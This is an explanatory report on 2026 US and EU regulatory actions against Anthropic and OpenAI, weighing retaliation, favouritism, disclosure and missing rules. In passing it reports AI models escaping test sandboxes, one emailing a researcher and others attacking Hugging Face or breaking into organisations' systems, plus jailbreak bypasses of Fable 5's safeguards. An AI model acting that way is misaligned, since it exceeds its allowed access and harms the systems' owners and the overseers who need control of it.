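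*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) explains that punishing a refusal is not automatically punishing speech, but it considers the remarks by Trump and Hegseth close to an admission that the company's views were part of the problem. The America First Policy Institute, which is aligned with the administration, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, but he thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates real uncertainty. That argument could justify replacing Claude in military systems, but it does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using it, or why a military contractor could not do unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing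 for these wider measures.

Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its challenge, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that the court would grant it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling. For now, the exclusion from military systems remains in force under the 2018 law, but Lin has set aside the designation under the other law.

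### Was the June order retaliation?

Both lawsuits concern the Pentagon's designation, so neither court has decided why the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Lin's test still helps organise the evidence. Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, and an order that took its newest products offline could deter other companies from criticising the government. It is uncertain whether the speech motivated the order.

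There is good evidence that officials were hostile to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that key officials saw the company's leaders as "woke doomsters" and that some relished imposing the designation. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that the White House at one point considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely, and that Hegseth told Congress an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. The conflict was still active in June, when Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation on the 3rd and both sides filed new briefs in Washington on the 4th.

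Lin's injunction also gave any official who wanted to hurt Anthropic a reason to look for another way to do it. Since 26 March, it had blocked the February and March measures at issue in her case, but it left the government free to use other lawful powers. Such an official could have seen export controls as an option. This shows only that officials had an opportunity, and no public document shows that anyone reasoned this way.

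The timing suggests that the June order was a response to a security problem rather than to political relationships. The February sanctions came one day after Amodei's public refusal, while the June order came three days after Fable 5's launch and one day after Amazon reported a bypass of the model's safeguards. In their February posts, Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's attitude and ideology, whereas David Sacks defended the June order by describing a security fault and denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Sacks is an ally of the administration, so his denial is weak evidence, but no similar posts are known from June.

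Lin distinguished a case from earlier in 2026 in which federal employees' unions had challenged an executive order. The appeals court found that hostile remarks in the talking points accompanying the order did not prove retaliation, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and the government would have issued it anyway. A lawyer defending the June order would rely on that decision, since officials had said harsh things about Anthropic but also had a specific report of a fault.

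By June, relations with the White House had improved. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials held talks about Mythos that Anthropic described as productive. "There's progress with the White House," one official told Axios, but not with the Pentagon. Officials had also approved Anthropic's list of 111 Mythos Preview users, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were trying to ruin the company. Lin treated this cooperation as evidence that nobody really feared sabotage by Anthropic. The same reasoning does not apply to the export controls, because in June the government said it feared that outsiders would misuse the model, and officials could fear that while wanting to use Mythos themselves.

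### Favour to OpenAI

Officials could have been lenient with OpenAI without wanting to harm anyone else, so favouritism and retaliation are separate claims. The documented evidence of favouritism starts with OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei in the February meeting that the military had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI took the work on the terms Hegseth wanted.

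Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also had access to President Trump. A photograph in the Center for American Progress article shows him talking with Trump at a meeting of world leaders and technology executives in France on 17 June, five days after the order against Anthropic. Trump was sitting next to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, so Google also had an opportunity to talk to him.

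Such meetings can build goodwill, but they do not show what the officials who dealt with Anthropic on 12 June knew or wanted. Connecting OpenAI's access with the decision would require evidence that the company asked for lenient treatment or that an official considered its relations with the president. Lobbying and political donations would not by themselves show influence on the order either. The lawsuits are little help because they concern how the government treated Anthropic. Amodei makes the accusation directly in his memo, but he wrote it in anger on the night of the ban, about a competitor, and months before the export controls.

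### Companies with officials' attention

The clearest evidence that private companies influenced the order is that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. These calls could have led to unequal treatment even if every official acted in good faith, because an administration that receives complaints about only one company's model will naturally investigate that model.

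It is much less clear whether any caller meant to hurt a competitor. Amazon builds its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and, according to AsiaOne, its main supplier of cloud computing. The order that took Anthropic's products offline damaged Amazon's own investment. The other callers remain unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or another rival was among them. People at rival companies did not necessarily welcome Anthropic's troubles. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, according to Clearinghouse.

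### The limits on GPT-5.6

The best evidence against favouritism is that the administration restricted OpenAI two weeks later. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that on 24 June Altman told employees the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had also called the White House meeting about Fable 5 on 12 June.

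OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Altman announced the change as "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI's political access therefore did not exempt it from release controls, which delayed the launch by about two weeks.

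This evidence is weaker against the claim of retaliation. A government can punish one company and still restrain another for ordinary security reasons. It can also restrain them in different ways. Here it gave Anthropic a binding order but made a request of OpenAI, which had time to rearrange its launch. Delaying a launch costs a company sales, but withdrawing a product also disrupts the work of customers who have begun to depend on it.

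If Anthropic had first declined a request, as officials say, that would innocently explain part of the difference in treatment. Officials may also have learned from the trouble over Fable 5 that asking before a launch is more sensible than acting afterwards. But when OpenAI agreed to the request, it knew from Anthropic's case that the government could shut down a product. The Center for American Progress argues that the order acted as an implicit threat to every later developer. If so, the request to OpenAI was less voluntary than it sounded, and comparing it with the order exaggerates how gently the government treated OpenAI.

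The export controls lasted only 18 days, which is also evidence against a plan to cripple Anthropic. By contrast, Hegseth had called his own decision "final", and the military exclusion has outlasted the summer. But the controls could still have been a punishment, even though they were short. The government argued in Lin's court that it would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic if its real objection had been to the company's speech. The district court thought the negotiations supported the opposite conclusion, since officials could make a public example of Anthropic first and quietly reach an agreement later. Officials could have done the same with the export controls, although so far the evidence that they were making a public example of the company in June is much weaker.

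### What would show a political motive

A record of conflict cannot settle whether political relationships decided who was restricted, because officials had treated Anthropic well while the conflict was already under way. Between February and June they approved customers for Mythos Preview, discussed using it across the government and raised no known objection to Fable 5's launch. Amazon's report was the new development on 11 June. The conflict may still have affected how officials responded to the report, for example by making them less willing to believe Amodei or give him more time. Lin noted that in the Pentagon case the government eventually relied on "trust" as the only factor that set Anthropic apart from other developers. Such distrust can lead to unequal treatment even when officials have no wish to punish a company, and it can have reasonable causes, such as a dispute over a customer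 list, as well as political ones.

Internal records would be better evidence. The public knows about Michael's memorandum because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over the documents behind its decision. The equivalent for June would be the messages and notes of the officials who dealt with Anthropic on the 11th and 12th. Any discussion in them of Amodei's politics or the Pentagon lawsuits would support the charge of retaliation, and any discussion of OpenAI's ties to the president would support the charge of favouritism. A written assessment of the bypass, with a threshold that officials meant to apply to every company, would count against both charges. The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested in June that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and whether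 other models might face similar restrictions.

The other useful evidence would be a comparable case in which officials had the same information about a different company and did nothing. Anthropic's claim on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any bypass comes close, but Anthropic was under investigation, was describing a competitor, and made the claim on the day of the order. The report about Fable 5, by contrast, came from one of Anthropic's own investors. If government testers had repeated Amazon's test on GPT-5.5 and found the same results, and officials had then taken no action against OpenAI, security would be a much less plausible reason for the difference in treatment.

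## The case that openness about danger drew the restrictions

Governments learn much of what they know about a new AI model from its developer, which trains the model in private, runs most of the tests and decides which results to publish. A developer that describes its model as dangerous gives officials a reason to act and a product to name in an order. Officials may not realise there is anything to restrict if a rival says less about a similar model. According to the disclosure explanation, the US government restricted Anthropic first because the company had spent two months explaining why its best models needed restricting.

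David Sacks made a version of this argument on a podcast, saying that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". AsiaOne quotes him as saying that Amodei "spiked the cortisol level", though Sacks thought there was some truth in the warning. "Cyber weapon" seems to be Sacks's paraphrase, and he had an interest in blaming the company for the controls. But AsiaOne also reports that officials' concern began to grow after Anthropic's warning, and by June the administration was using Mythos as its measure of which models threatened national security.

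The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, blames both Anthropic and regulators. It says Anthropic fed public anxiety by claiming that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and that regulators "should be cutting through the hype, not feeding it". EFF objects that models with similar hacking abilities face only voluntary testing, but it cites no test results to show that the abilities are similar. It also suspects that the order may have been another punishment for Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon, so it only partly supports the disclosure explanation.

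### What each company said about its models

Both companies publish a system card with each major model, reporting how they tested it and what they found. Both also have a voluntary safety policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's model seems more dangerous on formal ratings alone. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rated it "High" for hacking, one level below the top. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low", but the company's assessment under its policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of AI research, not hacking. A footnote states that the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its upper tier of cyber risk, the ability to run whole attack operations without human help.

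The wording around these ratings gave the opposite impression. Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release largely because of Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and reported that the model could find unknown flaws with little human guidance and turn many of them into working exploits. The same card called it "alarming" that the world seemed on course for superhuman AI without stronger safety mechanisms. In one demonstration, the model escaped its closed test environment and emailed the researcher in charge. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* recounts the escape and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the launch "very much a PR play" but thought that the people panicking about its implications were right.

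Anthropic made another strong claim in June, when it announced that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". According to Axios, the company had recently found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 mainly as a model for coding, research and office work, and released it to paying users on the day it published the card. Its claims about hacking were specific and qualified. To reach "Critical", a model would have to develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 work for days on widely used software, including browsers. The model found promising faults and sometimes gained partial control, but it never produced a complete exploit. It was weakest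 at judging which faults were worth pursuing.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained this first version to be more permissive, not much more capable. The announcement still includes an example in which a user asks the model to try an exploit on a live target, and the model writes the attack program and takes over a test server. OpenAI surrounded the example with endorsements from companies such as Cisco and Intel, and wrote throughout about helping defenders.

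Anthropic also limited access more than OpenAI did. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations at first, whereas OpenAI offered an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of vetted defenders. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI's broader release gave the administration an approach it could prefer to Anthropic's. Officials can also take very limited access as a sign that a model is dangerous, regardless of the conclusions in its system card.

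But tone explains only part of the contrast. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview comes close to OpenAI's definition of "Critical", and OpenAI found in testing that GPT-5.5 did not meet that definition. If both companies reported accurately, Anthropic sounded more worried in April because it had the more dangerous model. The argument that openness drew the restrictions is stronger for late June, when the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos 5 on at least one benchmark and OpenAI still presented it as a tool for defenders.

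### How a voluntary commitment creates exposure

A voluntary commitment, a safety promise that a developer makes without being required to, can expose the developer to complaints that a less forthcoming company would avoid. Fable 5 is an example. In April Anthropic said that ordinary users would get Mythos-level models only once it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try new safeguards on a less risky model first. Willison quotes the statement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* and calls the delay a reasonable trade-off. After that, anyone could ask whether a public release met the standard Anthropic had promised.

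To show that Fable 5's safeguards worked, Anthropic had to test them and publish the results. It reported that a bug bounty, a scheme that invites outsiders to find faults, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. It also reported that its filters had stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody had tried to evade the filters in that test. But Anthropic admitted that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial. Three days before the order, Anthropic had thus published evidence that its safeguards might fail. No official is known to have relied on that admission.

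Checks like these depend on people the developer does not control. Bounty hunters, contractors, government testers and large customers can all find a fault, and some of them can report it to officials, as Amazon did.

A strict standard also makes more behaviour count as failure. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 would do the code review in Amazon's report without any trick. If so, the same work was a jailbreak in Fable 5 and an ordinary function in GPT-5.5 only because Anthropic had chosen to block more. OpenAI also set limits, and in its own example the standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw. But those limits left more room for routine code review, so the same test would have given Amazon less to report.

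Regular publication has a similar effect over time. Anthropic periodically reports on the overall risk from its models, and after the summer's security incidents it had to record its "increased uncertainty" in one of these reports. A company that published no such estimates would have had nothing to revise in public, but it would also have had less to show investigators asking whether it had been careful.

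### Promises that become legal duties

Some laws make a developer's own promises enforceable. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

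A large developer therefore can't protect itself by staying silent, because it has to publish a framework. But the developer writes much of the content, so making more commitments gives it more to violate. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking, and the group read OpenAI's published framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The accusation relied on OpenAI's own documents, but only the attorney general can bring a case.

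Anthropic seems to have separated its voluntary promises from the commitments it can be fined for breaking. Its card for Mythos Preview mentions a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the voluntary policy. For regulatory purposes, the framework defines catastrophic risk partly by thresholds close to those in SB 53: more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 under both documents. This separation lets the company keep ambitious promises in one document and legal obligations in the other, although the ban on misleading statements covers what it says about catastrophic risk anywhere.

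The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it and send reports on their models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

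In principle, signing the code should reduce a company's regulatory risk. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and warned that other companies might receive more requests for information because it would know less about them. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to prove that it meets them.

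Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to compare with these promises. Later that month the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some developers received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko, *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*). If so, those companies avoided a formal request by being open. But the Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether signatories were treated better than non-signatories.

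### The European investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two signatories that reported their own accidents, are likely to be the first companies to face formal investigations under these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

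Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them about the incidents before going public. The Next Web quoted Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complaining about the OpenAI incident: "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts may be true, since the companies could have told the Commission but not Parliament.

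The companies then handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On 9 October the Commission's scientific advisers held a special meeting about losing control of models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A breach could cost a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

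This is good evidence that disclosure can lead to official scrutiny, but it does not explain unequal treatment, because the Commission has treated the two companies alike. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model, and the reports of planned investigations do not name Meta. That would support the disclosure explanation if Meta had said less about an equally serious incident, but the public evidence does not establish this. Silence might not have protected OpenAI or Anthropic either, because the organisations their models attacked could have discovered and reported the break-ins. The Commission has also launched a whistleblower tool and is adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to Fortune (2026), so it should depend less on what companies choose to tell it in future.

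Whether the AI Act covers the incidents is disputed. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's models were unreleased and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the AI Office has any power over them. The exemption would be weaker for a model already on sale.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, a definition that fits an unplanned escape poorly.

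The Commission has also suggested that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called this "not enough for legal certainty" and said the law would need updating if the exemption proved too broad. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

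How much the companies risked by being open depends on whether the exemption applies. If it does, they volunteered information about conduct that the Act did not regulate, and most of their legal trouble came from disclosing it. If it does not, the Act already required them to report serious incidents, and keeping quiet could have been a violation.

Even a successful case would differ from the American order of 12 June. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry in Ireland, told MLex that the AI Office's strongest power is to impose fines. The Act allows the Commission to request that a company restrict or withdraw a model, but the penalty for refusing is also a fine.

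### Disclosure that brought cooperation, and disclosure that brought nothing

Anthropic's warnings did not immediately lead to the June order. Before announcing Mythos Preview, the company briefed the Commerce Department, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and other senior officials, and within weeks the NSA was using the model despite the Pentagon's blacklist. Anthropic also attracted partners such as JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation to Project Glasswing, which made sense only if the danger was real. The export controls came sixty-six days after the announcement. If describing a model as dangerous were enough to provoke an order, officials would have had reason to issue one in April.

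The disclosure explanation fits the White House's objection to wider access that month better than it fits the June order. Officials had no report of a failed safeguard at the time, and they feared misuse, which was Anthropic's own stated reason for limiting access. But they also worried about computing power, which suggests that Anthropic's claims had also made them want the model for themselves.

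Something similar happened in Europe, where OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in the spring while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos. IAPP reported that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, because the invitation came at short notice. Agence Europe reported that the company did offer ENISA access to the model. European officials pressed Anthropic because it had announced a dangerous model and then kept it from them. More openness might have satisfied them, and OpenAI's example shows that a company can use calmer language while giving regulators more access.

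OpenAI's disclosures also count against this explanation. The company let American and British government testers examine GPT-5.5 before release and published its "High" rating, and no restriction is known to have followed. OpenAI called its next model, GPT-5.6, a meaningful step up in hacking ability, but rated it below "Critical" and told the public that it was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks. The administration asked for a limited release despite these reassurances, although by then Mythos had already alarmed officials about models of this kind.

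The June order also followed a report from Amazon, not a statement by Anthropic. Supporters of the disclosure explanation can reply that Anthropic's warnings made the report frightening, and that a Treasury Secretary would otherwise have had little interest in a trick for getting a model to review code. That is plausible, but it makes Amazon's report the immediate cause and disclosure a background condition. The NSA had also used Mythos Preview by June, so the government could judge the model's abilities from its own experience as well as from what Anthropic had told it.

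## The case that missing rules and limited reach explain the difference

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, the United States had no published standard for when an AI model was too dangerous to release. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had told agencies to design one by 1 August. Officials who believed they faced an emergency had to decide for themselves how much danger was too much, which department should act and under what law. This explanation does not require anyone to have disliked Anthropic or favoured OpenAI. Fair-minded people who decide case by case will still treat similar cases differently, and the first company to reach a new level of capability will meet officials who have never dealt with such a model.

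In the spring that company was Anthropic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) identified Mythos in early May as the first model to cause a panic, and reported that GPT-5.5 had since matched it. The match complicates the explanation, because if a new level of capability provoked the response, officials should have reacted as well to GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April. Officials said other models fell short of the bar Mythos had set, but they had no published threshold to cite.

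The government also improvised in deciding who handled each case. On 18 June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervened in single companies and published few standards. Amazon contacted Treasury Secretary Bessent about Fable 5, although he did not oversee AI testing. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and another architect of the administration's policy, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. A White House spokesperson said that Bessent and Cairncross were working closely together. But if the reporting is right, two similar warnings could have reached different officials in the same week and led to different outcomes.

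None of this explains why Anthropic in particular got the harsher treatment. On this account, the reason was timing, because officials faced their first crisis over a model already on sale, and by the time GPT-5.6 was ready they had learned to ask before the launch.

### Executive Order 14409

The order Trump signed on 2 June was meant to supply the missing rule. Its third section, as printed in the Federal Register, begins with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. The benchmark supports a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming skill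 in biology but ordinary skill in hacking could fall below the threshold.

A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. An unsigned May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, and some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

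Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long partners may have a model to themselves, or set a deadline for public release. A model could in principle stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

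The section's final clause says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That clause limits only the section itself, and a later provision preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence under export-control law ten days later without contradicting the order. Another provision prevents companies from claiming rights under the order in court, so a developer that thinks a rival got gentler treatment cannot use the order to sue.

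Just Security adds that the order cites no specific statute, and that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that lacked one. The voluntary scheme was also unfinished in June, so when a company wanted to keep talking while its model stayed online, officials could only make a request or issue an export order. The lack of any option in between is the strongest point in favour of the explanation, because it accounts for the sudden move from phone calls to a worldwide shutdown without appealing to motive.

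Besides the risk that developers would decline to take part, the Congressional Research Service noted that the criteria might be too narrow and that 30 days might be too short to find a model's flaws. It also noted that companies that do cooperate may face more probing questions from officials about a model's design, training data and test results.

### A licence with unknown requirements

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued when Trump signed the order that its voluntary programme would really be an involuntary licence. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that he had been proved right, because officials had first ended public access to Fable 5 and then had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. He thought one major problem was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get the licence, and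 that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

The officials' statements support Ball on that point, since in June they gave different conditions for lifting the controls on Anthropic. But he treats an export order and a request as parts of one regime, even though a company may lawfully refuse a request. His argument works best as a description of how developers had to behave. A company planning a July launch could not look up a standard and build to it, so it had to ask officials and wait.

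Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, reached a similar conclusion in August. Nolan quotes him predicting "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Ball and Thierer are hard to dismiss as opponents of the president, and both explain what happened without assuming a grudge against Anthropic.

Cairncross gave the official case against firmer rules on 1 October. He said that once the government enters the field directly, it tends to "want to adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that he thought this would slow innovation at a time when America's adversaries do not have the best models, and that he preferred collaboration with industry. His worry about direct intervention is reasonable, but officials had already withdrawn one company's products and approved another's customers.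 Avoiding formal rules had not prevented this and had only left companies unable to predict what officials would do.

Just Security argues, less charitably, that the lack of rules is deliberate. Broad discretion lets the White House reward allies and punish enemies, and large developers may like it as long as they are confident of their access. If so, missing rules and political favour are parts of the same explanation. The order leaves room for favouritism because the NSA's director decides which models are covered by a secret test, and the NSA belongs to the Department of War, whose secretary was fighting Anthropic in court. Nothing public shows that anyone has abused this power.

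### The August framework

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, but the public knows about it only through people who attended briefings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios, and an official said the administration was also engaging with "many more" companies. Those three were at the White House on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia and other leading firms. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

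By these accounts, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses a national security risk. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports, citing sources, that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". The definition therefore does little to help a developer predict a decision. The classified threshold may be more precise, but companies learn about it only if officials choose to tell them.

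The procedure is clearer than the definition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's staff might be unable to use their newest model freely while the government examined it. That would be a significant restriction, because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. This brings in more expertise but makes it harder to ensure that similar models are treated the same way.

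The government has kept more secret than the order required. The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, which people outside the government had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that the framework's being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which does not explain why it was withheld. Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a published list of tests might suggest ideas to attackers. Neither risk applies to publishing the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the way to appeal against a decision.

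### White House approval of early users

While agencies were still writing the framework, the White House was deciding who could use new models. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme now needed government approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and notes that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

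The approvals reportedly ran through a new programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026), again citing CNBC, describes it as a central body with authority over which partners get access to new models. It appears to be the clearinghouse that the June order directed the Treasury to create, but the clearinghouse's job under the order was to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order mentions choosing early users only as something developers and officials do together. If CNBC's sources are right, within seven weeks officials turned an offer of help into a power to refuse access, without publishing any change to the rules.

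The administration also did not publish criteria for approval. When Mythos 5 was due to return to selected organisations, the German broadcaster DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet them or on what grounds it would choose. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly shared the concern about the government picking who gets the best models. His company was by then subject to the same practice, so the two rivals were in roughly the same position on this point.

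### Attempts to make the framework public

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked Trump in September to release the framework, a request first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the framework the only federal check on AI models before deployment. The coalition argued that Congress could not legislate sensibly on AI without seeing the framework. It also warned that unaccountable control of such an important technology would probably reduce public trust in the government. The framework was still unpublished five weeks later, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing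 models with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, and that this administration has retaliated against an AI company before (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower set of documents, but the government then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

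In a refusal dated 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found. It had to describe each one, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The list includes the framework and a draft of the executive order from May, the only record the government offered on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

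The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that the partner names came from companies' confidential customer lists, and that some records contained internal deliberations or legal advice. The argument about customer lists is sound, since both thieves and competitors would like to know who holds a powerful hacking model. The national security claim fits poorly with the White House official's description of the framework to Axios in August as unclassified, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or classified only part of it.

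The dates on the list are the best documentary support for the view that officials improvised. The messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing customers for "covered" models before they had finished writing the definition. The government compiled the list in October and may have applied the term in hindsight, but the approvals still came before the framework.

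### Open models and small developers

The framework's written terms exclude open-weight models and state that nothing in the framework should restrict open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. Two models with the same hacking ability could therefore face different procedures only because one developer keeps its weights private.

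No official reason for the exemption is publicly known. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that officials seemed to fear a "closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. An exemption on those grounds would be coherent, because open models give customers an alternative to a few large companies. The order's opening section also condemns burdensome regulation, and a month-long review would burden small open-model developers most.

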